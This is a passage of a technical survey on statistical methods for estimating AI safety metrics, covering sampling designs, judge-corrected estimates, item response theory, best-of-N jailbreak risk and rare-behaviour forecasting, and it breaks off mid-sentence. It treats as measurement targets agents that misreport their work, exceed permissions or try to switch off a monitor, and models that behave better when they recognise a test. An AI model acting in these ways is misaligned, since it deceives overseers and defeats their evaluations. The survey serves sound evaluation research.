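Each of these methods is designed for one metric at a time. Kossen and colleagues choose items for a single loss, as do Berrada and colleagues. Liu and colleagues allocate labels for one average score, and Factorized Active Querying estimates one accuracy from answers marked right or wrong. An evaluator can reuse the same weights to estimate another metric without bias, but the estimate may be imprecise, as with any sample designed for one scoring rule.

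An evaluator could extend these sequential methods by drawing each item with probability proportional to the highest probability that any one metric's design would give it. This would multiply the number of draws needed by roughly the overhead, which is 2.96 for the three metrics in the transcript example. The two sets of flagged transcripts contribute 1 each, and the rest contribute 0.96. None of the four papers tests this extension.

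Other methods choose items for a different purpose and can't supply unbiased scores. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the best of several models. It always picks the question on which the leading candidates' answers differ most, and it needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. But it picks questions without randomness, so there are no selection probabilities to divide by.

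### How surveys allocate a sample to many variables

Survey statisticians have long planned samples for several variables at once. Chromy (1987), in *Design Optimization With Multiple Objectives*, describes a method that finds the cheapest sample meeting an accuracy limit for every variable. Let $x_h$ be the sample size in stratum $h$, $c_h$ the cost of one item there, and $V_{kh}/x_h$ the stratum's contribution to the variance for variable $k$. The problem is to minimise

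$$\sum_hc_hx_h\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_h\frac{V_{kh}}{x_h}\le V_k^*\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $V_k^*$ is the highest acceptable variance for variable $k$. The solution has the form

$$x_h=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k\lambda_kV_{kh}}{c_h}}.$$

The multipliers $\lambda_k$ set how much each variable influences the sample. The method starts with every multiplier at 1. It then calculates the sample sizes and the resulting variances, and multiplies each $\lambda_k$ by the square of the ratio of its variable's variance to that variable's limit. It repeats the calculation and the update until every variance is within its limit. A multiplier shrinks to zero if the sample needed for the other variables already estimates its variable more accurately than required.

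Chromy's example has three variables and a sample drawn in three stages, which could be districts, schools and students. Every unit costs 1. The table also shows what happens if one takes the largest requirement at each stage, as the maximum rule does for items:

| Design | Districts | Schools | Students | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First limit alone | 2.79 | 10.45 | 25.74 | 38.98 |
| Second limit alone | 6.44 | 6.44 | 18.21 | 31.08 |
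| Third limit alone | 6.24 | 6.24 | 26.48 | 38.98 |
| Largest requirement at each stage | 6.44 | 10.45 | 26.48 | 43.37 |
| Cheapest design for all limits | 4.83 | 8.83 | 26.49 | 40.15 |

The maximum rule costs 8% more than the cheapest design, which has fewer districts than the third variable alone would require and compensates with more schools. The difference is much smaller in the transcript example, because the three metrics need high probabilities for mostly different transcripts. The smallest sample that keeps each metric's error no higher than its own separate design would give has about 292 transcripts, compared with 296 under the maximum rule. Reading the four extra transcripts preserves the guarantee for user groups that nobody listed in advance.

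Tam (2026), in *More with Less*, criticises the maximum more strongly. He simulates a labour survey of a population of one million, with limits on relative error of 3% for the country and 8% for each of ten regions. Meeting the national limit alone takes 768 people for employment, 198 for hours worked and 68,697 for unemployment, which is much rarer. Taking the largest number in each stratum gives a sample of 68,697 and leaves one region with an error of 13.5% for unemployment. The smallest sample that meets every limit is 91,308. However, this comparison is uneven because Tam takes the maximum only over the designs for the national limits. If he had also included a design for each regional limit, the maximum would have met them all, with a sample of at least 91,308.

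The multipliers also show which metric makes a sample expensive. In Chromy's example, the multiplier for the first variable is about 420, so raising its variance limit from 0.050 to 0.051 saves about 0.42, or 1% of the cost. Relaxing the second limit saves nothing. *Sample allocation in multivariate surveys* (Bethel, 1989) gives a general formula for this sensitivity and a simple algorithm for the allocation. Statisticians still use these algorithms. For example, *Optimal Stratification of a Sampling Frame* (2026) uses the Bethel–Chromy algorithm to find the smallest sample for each way of dividing a population into strata.

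A laboratory may instead have a fixed budget of 400 readings and want the most accurate estimates it can get. The statistician Leslie Kish thought this was the more practical way to plan a survey. Chromy disagreed because he thought a compromise between opposing objectives could fail to meet any of them, and he advised clients to do one thing well or find more money. *Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariate Optimal Sample Allocation* (2026) applies the fixed-cost approach to Bethel's data on commercial establishments. It first minimises the largest sampling error, then holds the errors of the variables that determine it at that level while reducing the others. With 400 readings and accurate surrogates, the laboratory could reduce the errors for all three of its metrics to about 6.8% by selecting flagged transcripts with a probability of about 0.52 and the others with a probability of 0.02.

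All these calculations need the variances in advance. Agencies that repeat a survey can take them from the previous round. Tam uses a preliminary sample of 5% of the population, or about 50,000 people. In the laboratory's case, 5% of the bank would be 500 transcripts, which is more than it can read in total.

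## Combining cheap automatic scores with a few careful ones

So far, the evaluator has mostly used surrogates to choose items. Surrogates can also contribute to the estimate itself, as the predictions in Factorized Active Querying did. Suppose an automatic judge, typically a language model with written grading instructions, has scored all 10,000 transcripts for misreporting. The average of its scores is an estimate of the misreporting rate, but probably a biased one, because the judge makes mistakes. The laboratory can measure the average mistake on the transcripts its readers have scored and correct the estimate for it.

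This method is called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a name that dates from 2023. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) traces its formula for averages to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used since at least 1976.

### The correction and its error

Let $g_i$ be the reader's score for item $i$ and $s_i$ the judge's. The bank has $N$ items, and readers score a random sample $L$ of $n$ of them. The estimated average is

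$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in L}(g_i-s_i).$$

Every item has the same chance of entering $L$, so the second term on average equals the mean difference between the readers' and the judge's scores over the whole bank. Adding the judge's mean gives the readers' mean. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however inaccurate the judge's scores are.

The first term involves no chance once the judge has scored the bank, so all the error comes from the second:

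$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac1n\left(1-\frac nN\right)S^2_{g-s},$$

where $S^2_{g-s}$ is the variance of the differences across the bank. Without a judge, the formula is the same but with the variance of the readers' scores. The judge helps if the differences vary less than the scores do. A judge that rates every transcript exactly two points too high on a severity scale is as useful as a perfect one.

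Suppose 500 of the 10,000 transcripts contain misreporting, and readers score a random 400. Here are two possible judges:

| | Misreporting flagged | False flags | Judge's average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No judge | – | – | – | 1.07 points |
| Judge A | 450 | 100 | 5.5% | 0.60 points |
| Judge B | 300 | 600 | 9.0% | 1.37 points |

With judge A, 400 readings give an estimate about as precise as 1,170 readings would without a judge. With judge B, they are equivalent to only about 250, even though judge B is right on 92% of the transcripts and those it flags are 15 times as likely to contain misreporting as the rest. For yes-or-no scores, the variance of the differences between judge and reader is roughly the share of transcripts on which they disagree. Because misreporting is uncommon, a program that never flags anything disagrees with the readers on only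 5% of transcripts, while judge B disagrees on 8%.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight. An evaluator can multiply the judge's scores by a number $\lambda$ in both terms, which gives the variance

$$\frac1n\left(1-\frac nN\right)\left[S_g^2-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)+\lambda^2S_s^2\right].$$

This is smallest at $\lambda=\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)/S_s^2$, where the bracket equals $S_g^2(1-\rho^2)$, with $\rho$ the correlation between the two sets of scores. For judge B the best weight is 0.31, and the standard error falls to 0.97 points, slightly lower than with no judge. Only a very good judge greatly reduces the number of readings needed, since a tenfold cut requires a correlation of about 0.95.

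In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$ from labelled items. If the same items are also used to compute the correction, the metric estimate is no longer exactly unbiased and its calculated error is too small. Both problems shrink as the sample grows, but they matter with 20 or 40 labels.

The judge also can't reduce the error from the choice of the bank. If the laboratory wants the rate in the population, the standard error with judge A is 0.64 points instead of 0.60.

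### An early application to model evaluation

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) tested PPI on three evaluation problems. It measured the gain in effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same accuracy without a judge.

They first estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, using each classifier's confidence in its own answers as the judge. This raised the effective sample size by about 50%. They then evaluated seven models that predict the effects of protein mutations, with an eighth model as the judge. The gain was again about 50%, but only when they tuned $\lambda$. Giving the judge full weight made the estimates worse than using human labels alone. Third, they ranked 20 language models from people's preferences between pairs of answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The effective sample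 size rose by 20% to 25%, so 400 human labels would give estimates about as precise as 500 would without the judge.

Boyeau and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the labelled items are not a random sample of the bank. Readers who pick suspicious transcripts by hand would measure the judge's mistakes on suspicious transcripts only. If the chances of selection are unequal but known, the evaluator can divide each difference by its inclusion probability:

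$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\left[\sum_i s_i+\sum_i\frac{a_i\,(g_i-s_i)}{\pi_i}\right].$$

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also works with a multi-objective sample. With PPI, the items that most need a high inclusion probability are those where the judge is likely to be wrong, not those with high scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings where the choice of items depends on earlier answers. According to the paper, most work on PPI doesn't allow this.

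For very rare behaviour, a judge may be far more useful for choosing which items to read than for scoring them. One example is the program whose 300 flags included nine of the ten attempts to switch off a monitor. With 400 items read at random, treating its flags as scores gave a relative error of 825% at full weight and 153% at the best weight, barely better than the 155% without a judge. Using the flags to choose which items to read reduced the error to 98%.

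### One labelled sample, several corrections

Both the readers and the judge can score each transcript under all five of the laboratory's rules. The same 400 readings then give an unbiased correction for each metric, based on the differences between the readers' scores and the judge's. The errors in these corrections are correlated because the corrections share a sample. Boyeau and colleagues show how to estimate the covariances, which an evaluator needs for simultaneous intervals.

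A correction for one metric can't be reused for another. Judge A overstates misreporting by half a point. If it catches only half of the 800 transcripts in which the agent exceeded its permissions, and raises no false alarms, its average for that metric is 4% when the true rate is 8%. Subtracting half a point, as for misreporting, would give 3.5%, but the correct adjustment is to add four points.

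The same problem arises between user groups under a single rule. Suppose 2,000 users did not write in English and 100 of their transcripts contain misreporting. Judge A flags all 100, but its 100 false flags also all fall in this group, so it flags 10% of the group's transcripts instead of 5%. The overall correction would only lower this to 9.5%. A correction from the group's own labels is unbiased, but it rests on about 80 readings and has a standard error of 2.4 points. The readings alone would give the same standard error, so a judge that nearly halves the error overall may not reduce it at all for one group.

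### Borrowing from related metrics

With few labels per metric, the correction becomes the main source of error. Emmenegger and colleagues ask whether labels for other metrics can help. They call each average to be estimated a *task*, and they consider dozens of tasks that use the same kind of human label and the same automatic judge.

Averaging the corrections over all the tasks and applying the result to each one introduces bias if the judge's errors differ between tasks. Correcting the remaining error with the task's own labels removes this bias, but it also removes the benefit of averaging. This is because adding a constant to every judge score raises the judge's mean and lowers the correction by the same amount, so the estimate doesn't change. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't help either if the evaluator tunes $\lambda$, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

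Once $\lambda$ is at its best value, only fitting a curve to the judge's scores can reduce the variance further. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and readers give the same transcripts 0, 0 and 1. The best $\lambda$ leaves 25% of the variance. Replacing each judge score with the readers' average at that score leaves none. In general, the further reduction possible is the share of variance that the best curve explains minus the share that the best straight line explains.

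The researchers' main method, GREPPI, learns this curve from the other tasks. For each task, it takes the following steps:

1. It fits a nondecreasing curve from judge scores to human scores, using the labelled items of every other task.
2. It applies the curve to all of this task's judge scores.
3. It corrects the average with this task's own labels.

The curve doesn't depend on the labels used in the third step, so with $\lambda=1$ the estimate is unbiased even if the other tasks are completely different. A misleading curve widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The guarantee still applies to each score separately, and it holds approximately when the sample is large enough.

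This argument holds only if each task has its own random draw. The laboratory uses the same 400 transcripts for all five metrics, so a curve fitted to the other four metrics would depend on the same draw used for the correction. The laboratory could avoid this problem by fitting the curve on half of the transcripts and correcting with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

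A yes-or-no judge gives the method less information. Its scores take only two values, and a straight line passes through any two points, so no curve can beat the best $\lambda$. Other tasks with the same pattern of errors could still supply that weight, so the evaluator wouldn't have to estimate it from a few labels.

The researchers tested their methods on answers to election questions before the 2024 US presidential election. They wanted to know whether a model's answer changed in substance when the user mentioned a race or a political party. Each task compared one model's answers to two versions of a prompt, such as "I am a Republican" and "I am a Democrat". Three models and 24 pairs of prompts made 72 tasks, with 186 questions each. For 40 questions per task, five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning. In total, 5,760 participants gave 14,400 ratings.

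Nobody knows the true human average for all 186 questions, so the researchers first ran a test with GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GREPPI had the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. It also beat a method that learns the curve from the task's own few labels. At small sample sizes, tuning $\lambda$ made every method's intervals too narrow, so they contained the truth less often than they should have. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 improved this, so the researchers did the same for the human ratings. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of those, GREPPI again gave the narrowest intervals, but the researchers could not check how often these contained the truth.

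These tasks are unusually alike because they use the same questions and rating instructions. In simulations with very different tasks, the shared curve fitted none of them well. A second method, AREPPI, did better by mixing the shared curve with one learned from each task's own labels. A laboratory could more plausibly share a curve between language groups under one rule than between behaviors as different as misreporting and trying to switch off a monitor.

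### Predicting a full score from a few items

PPI saves readings, but the laboratory still has to run its model on the whole bank to give the judge something to score. *Item response theory* avoids even that, by predicting how a model would do on items that it never sees. Psychologists developed the theory for human exams. A common version, the two-parameter model, gives each tested model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The chance of passing is

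$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes the item half the time. The item's discrimination sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. An item's information about ability is $a_j^2P_{mj}(1-P_{mj})$. If two items have equal discrimination, one that a model passes half the time is therefore about five times as informative as one it passes 95% of the time.

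The evaluator estimates each item's parameters from earlier models' answers and then tests a new model on a few informative items. These items can be the same for every model or, in *computerized adaptive testing*, depend on the model's answers so far. The evaluator then uses the new model's answers to estimate its ability, and predicts its score on the full test from that estimate.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 language models. They found that three abilities explain 77% of the variation between models across the benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. They then built a fixed test of 25 items for each ability and checked these tests on randomly held-out models. The typical error was 0.047 for refusal,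 compared with 0.062 for random sets of 25 items. It was 0.041 compared with 0.048 for truthfulness, and 0.065 compared with 0.067 for contextual harm.

The researchers' post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. Errors that small are hard to reconcile with the truthfulness test, whose ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.83 with the full ranking. The errors are more likely measured on the scores' 0-to-1 scale, which would make them four to seven percentage points.

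The post also claims that 1% to 3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and their rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. Ten random items require just as little testing, so most of the reduction in testing comes from accepting a less precise score, and choosing items adaptively recovers some of the precision. With 25 items the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

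Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues also applied adaptive testing to safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the two sets of savings agree.

A short test works best when its metrics rise and fall together. Two of the benchmarks give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and a third gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on the first two tend to do badly on the third. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three scores, a 25-item test recovered the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the third score, so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. An evaluator who cares about both safety and helpfulness can't simply reverse a score and needs a separate estimate of each.

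The estimates for each item are also uncertain. When the researchers fitted item response theory to half of the models and picked the 25 most discriminating items of one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Stronger statistical assumptions raised this to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human data for which the standard methods were designed. Exams usually have thousands of test-takers, while this study had thousands of items and fewer than 200 models.

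### When the next model is different

PPI relies on a random draw that the evaluator controls, so its guarantee holds for any model, even one that behaves unlike all earlier models. A score predicted with item response theory relies on the new model following the pattern of the old ones. If it doesn't, asking more of the same chosen items won't fix the problem.

The risk is greatest for new kinds of harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the models had the same result, since these don't help distinguish between models. The short test therefore can't detect when a new model complies with a request that every earlier model refused. They also drew their held-out models at random from the same group as the models used for fitting. They caution that future models will need their own calibration, and that reproducing a benchmark's results with a short test doesn't show that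 the benchmark predicts safety in use.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests what happens when the new models are less similar to the old ones. The researchers fitted several methods to models from the weakest 50% or 70% and tested them on the strongest 30%, using a tenth of the questions. The plain average over a random sample beat every method that relied on the old models' patterns, including one based on item response theory, except for a close relative of PPI. That method corrects its predictions with the new model's answers to random questions, and its advantage over the plain average was within the margin of error.

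The loss can be smaller. *Zipbench* (2026) built short benchmarks from models in a window covering 75% of the accuracy ranking and tested them on models outside it. The average error was 0.031 for its own method and 0.038 for tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory. Other methods did much worse, with errors of up to 0.223. The gap between old and new models was smaller here, and the comparison did not include a plain random sample. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) also argues that new models often don't behave enough like old ones for a fixed short benchmark to work well.

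A laboratory testing its strongest model yet has a harder task because it can learn only from weaker models. It can still use their results safely by treating predictions based on them as judge scores and correcting those predictions with the new model's answers to a random sample of items. Factorized Active Querying does this, sampling items with unequal but known probabilities.

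## Safety metrics that are not simple averages

The guarantees so far cover totals, weighted totals without negative weights, and any total divided by a known number, such as a violation rate or mean severity. But many safety metrics do not have these forms, including the share of a model's non-refusals that are harmful, the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts, and the failure rate in the worst category of harm.

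### Ratios

Let $g_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is a harmful answer, and let $h_i$ be 1 if it is an answer rather than a refusal. The share of answers that are harmful is $R=T_g/T_h$. If a program can reliably recognise refusals, the laboratory can count the answers in the whole bank and needs a sample only to estimate $T_g$. Otherwise it estimates both totals and reports $\hat R=\hat T_g/\hat T_h$.

Both estimates can be unbiased while their ratio is not. If the denominator comes out at half its true value, the ratio doubles, but if it comes out half as large again, the ratio falls only by a third. The size of the bias follows from the fact that $\hat R\,\hat T_h=\hat T_g$, which averages $T_g$:

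$$\mathbb E[\hat R]-R=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R,\hat T_h)}{T_h}.$$

The covariance of two variables is never larger than the product of their standard deviations, so the bias is at most the standard deviation of $\hat R$ times the relative error of the denominator. If that relative error is 10%, the bias is at most a tenth of the standard deviation of $\hat R$, and the evaluator can ignore it.

The usual approximate interval treats the ratio as a total of the differences $e_i=g_i-\hat R\,h_i$. With independent inclusion, it is

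$$\hat R\pm\frac{1.96}{\hat T_h}\sqrt{\sum_i a_i\,e_i^2\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i^2}}.$$

This works badly when the sample contains few of the items that make up the denominator. Suppose the model answered 100 requests in the bank and 40 of the answers were harmful. A program flags exactly those 40, readers check all of them, and every other response has a 5% chance of selection. The sample contains about three of the 60 harmless answers, each counting as 20. The estimated harmful share averages 45% instead of 40%. About one sample in 20 contains no harmless answers, which gives an estimate of 100% with a calculated standard error of zero.

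A plain random sample avoids the bias because the answers in it are a random sample of all the answers. But a sample of 400 of the 10,000 responses would include only about four of the 100 answers. If the model had answered just 20 requests, 44% of samples would contain no answers, and the ratio would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

The solution is to include $h$ in the family of scoring rules when designing the sample. If the estimated totals of $g$ and $h$ are both within 10% of their true values, their ratio is at most 18% too low or 22% too high. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the harmful share exceeds a limit, such as 10%, can avoid the division. The total of $g_i-0.1\,h_i$ is positive exactly when the share is above that limit, and the sample gives an unbiased estimate of this total.

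### Success within several attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, study the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. If an evaluator makes $n$ attempts on a prompt and $c$ succeed, the standard unbiased estimate is

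$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom nk .$$

The fraction is the share of sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Any given set contains no success with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the fraction's expected value is also $(1-p)^k$.

With one success in 10 attempts and $k=5$, the estimate is 0.50, because half of all sets of five attempts include the successful one. The *plug-in* value, which puts the observed rate of 10% into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$, is $1-0.9^5=0.41$. Plug-in values are too low on average because the formula's curve bends downwards, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it.

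The unbiased estimate can serve as an item's score in any of the earlier designs, but the evaluator must compute it for each prompt before averaging. Suppose half the prompts never succeed and the other half succeed on 20% of attempts. An attacker who tries each prompt 10 times will succeed at least once with about 45% of them. Pooling the attempts first gives a success rate of 10% per attempt, which leads to an incorrect estimate of about 65%.

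No unbiased estimate exists when $k$ is larger than $n$. The expected value of any estimate from $n$ attempts is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. The target $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$, so the two cannot agree for every $p$. With one attempt, for example, the expected value of any estimate is a straight line in $p$, while the chance of at least one success in two attempts is the curve $2p-p^2$.

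Going further requires an assumption about how $p$ varies between prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family for numbers between 0 and 1. Let $S_n$ be the share of prompts broken within $n$ attempts. For large $n$ and $N$, the assumption gives

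$$1-S_N\approx(1-S_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is one of the two parameters, fitted to the numbers of successes. If 30% of prompts are still unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha=0.4$, about 12% will be unbroken after 1,000.

The test covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in value. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by six points, so the remaining error mostly makes models look safer than they are. Ranking attacks by their success rates on a single attempt can also be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the prompt worked less often than a trained attack at first, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

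Kazdan and colleagues fit the same kind of distribution and give each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far. This makes sense because at large $k$ it hardly matters whether an easy prompt succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. They point out that even unlimited attempts would not make the prediction exact if the true distribution isn't a beta distribution. The formula implies that every prompt eventually succeeds, which no finite test can confirm. Both papers assume that attempts are independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

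### When the sample contains no failures

If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This is at least 5% as long as

$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 400 trials, this limit is 0.75%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

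A targeted sample can give a weaker upper limit on the number of failures than a random one. If 400 transcripts drawn at random from the laboratory's 10,000 contain no failures, the bank may still hold up to 73. The earlier design for three metrics sampled about 296 transcripts, but gave most of the bank only a 1% chance of selection. If that sample contained no failures, there could still be up to 298 among the unflagged transcripts.

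### The worst category and the worst case

Suppose the laboratory tests 50 categories of harm with 400 prompts each. The highest of the 50 estimated failure rates will usually be too high, as with the best of several models. But the evaluator can get a valid upper limit on the worst category's true rate by calculating a 95% upper limit for each category and reporting the highest, with no correction for the number of categories. This works because the category with the highest true rate is fixed, though unknown, so the reported limit is correct whenever the limit for that one category holds. If no category has a failure, the worst rate is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. Saying which category is worst does require a simultaneous guarantee.

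Testing the 50 categories still takes 20,000 prompts. Wu and colleagues show that when categories share no items, estimating only the worst rate can take as many tests as estimating every rate. Any category might be the worst, so the evaluator has to test each one thoroughly.

The 95th percentile of severity is the level that 5% of transcripts exceed, so it can be estimated from the share of transcripts above each threshold. A random sample of 2,050 transcripts estimates this share to within 3 percentage points at every threshold, so the estimated 95th percentile lies between the true 92nd and 98th percentiles. The same margin gives no upper limit for the 99th percentile, but the evaluator can instead use the severity of the most severe transcript in the sample. With 299 independent transcripts, this severity is at or above the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and the same guarantee for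 the 99.9th percentile requires 2,995 transcripts. A sample of any size leaves unknown how severe the very worst behaviour can be.

Claims that a model never fails are harder still. Wu and colleagues consider a system that either never fails or fails on one short, randomly placed run of consecutive inputs. Very simple programs can behave this way. Suppose the input is a 40-bit number, with about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the run is 2,001 values long. A tester who can only query the system and makes 137 million queries has at least a 75% chance of missing the run entirely, however the queries are chosen. The tester therefore can't reliably estimate the number of failing inputs to within 1,000. A random test of that size without failures would still show that the failure *rate* is below about 1 in 46 million, but at that rate as many as 24,000 inputs could fail.

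### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A developer who expects a billion queries can't run a billion tests, so several groups have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the probability $p$ that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. Most queries have a tiny $p$, and most of the risk comes from the few with the largest $p$.

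The method assumes that $-\log p$ for the riskiest query in $n$ follows a power law in $n$. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has $p=10^{-6}$ and the top 1 in 1,000 has $p=10^{-4}$. The exponent of 10 has shrunk by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$, for a tenfold increase in queries. If this continues, it reaches about $-2.7$ at 1 in 10,000 and $-1.8$ at 1 in 100,000, where $p$ is nearly 2%. In practice, the method fits the power law to the ten highest values in the test, so the forecast depends heavily on which queries the test happened to include.

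Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

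Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The extrapolation never went beyond three orders of magnitude, so its accuracy at a billion queries is unknown.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient way to measure $p$ for a single query. The method alters the model's internal activations so that the model gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of an answer. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the inverse-probability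 estimate, and it matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and doesn't correct for a judge's mistakes.

Their experiments also show that testing only one answer per query can miss many requests that can produce harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

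*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of severe responses using only the model's responses. The method starts from random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, a random prompt has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a response that reaches the last round's cutoff. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long responses. But the prompts are artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the results changed substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

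### When the model recognises the test

All these estimates describe how a model behaves on test items. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Suppose it recognises a share $r$ of the test items, misbehaves on those with probability $a$, and misbehaves with probability $b$ whenever it believes the use is real. The rate in the bank is then

$$r\,a+(1-r)\,b .$$

With $r=90\%$, $a=0$ and $b=5\%$, the bank's rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in deployment. Reading every transcript would confirm the 0.5% exactly but bring it no closer to the deployment rate. If the model recognised every item, the bank's rate would contain no information about $b$. The rule for samples without failures also gives a weaker bound on $b$. After 400 trials without a failure, $b$ could still be 7.5% if $r=90\%$, and the evaluator usually doesn't know $r$.

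More realistic test items should make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Eshra and colleagues point to OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs in conversations like those in deployment. Its estimates also become less precise when the behaviour is rare.

Small differences between test and deployment can matter even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the change somewhat, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap of five orders of magnitude. An estimate based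 on a bank with only the original wording would have been almost zero for that request.

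## How feedback from a shared test set biases later estimates

Suppose the laboratory scores a model on a test set, tells the developers the result and tests their next model on the same items. The developers keep the changes that raised the score. Some of those changes happened to help only on the sampled items, so the next model fits the sample slightly better than it fits the rest of the bank.

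The proof of unbiasedness then fails, because the score $g_i$ depends on the sample. Item $i$ now contributes on average

$$\frac{\mathbb E[a_i\,g_i]}{\pi_i}=\mathbb E[g_i\mid a_i=1].$$

The estimate reflects the model's expected score on each item when that item is in the sample. If the model does better on sampled items than on others, the estimate is too high. Error bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound fail for the same reason. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that published scores are enough to cause this problem, even when the test set stays hidden and no test item leaks into training.

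### A majority vote against a hidden test set

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and an attacker never sees them. The attacker submits 1,000 programs that answer at random, but each always gives the same answer to the same question. Their scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The attacker reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then builds a final program that gives the majority answer of all 1,000. Allouah and Duchi trace this kind of attack to a 2015 paper by Blum and Hardt.

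A normal variable lies $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from its mean on average. After the reversals, each program is therefore right on a given test question with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\approx50.4\%,$$

where $n=10{,}000$. Out of 1,000 votes on a question, about 504 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The majority is right about 60% of the time. On fresh questions the votes are coin tosses, and the final program scores 50%. With $k$ submissions, for $k$ well below $n$, the overstatement is about

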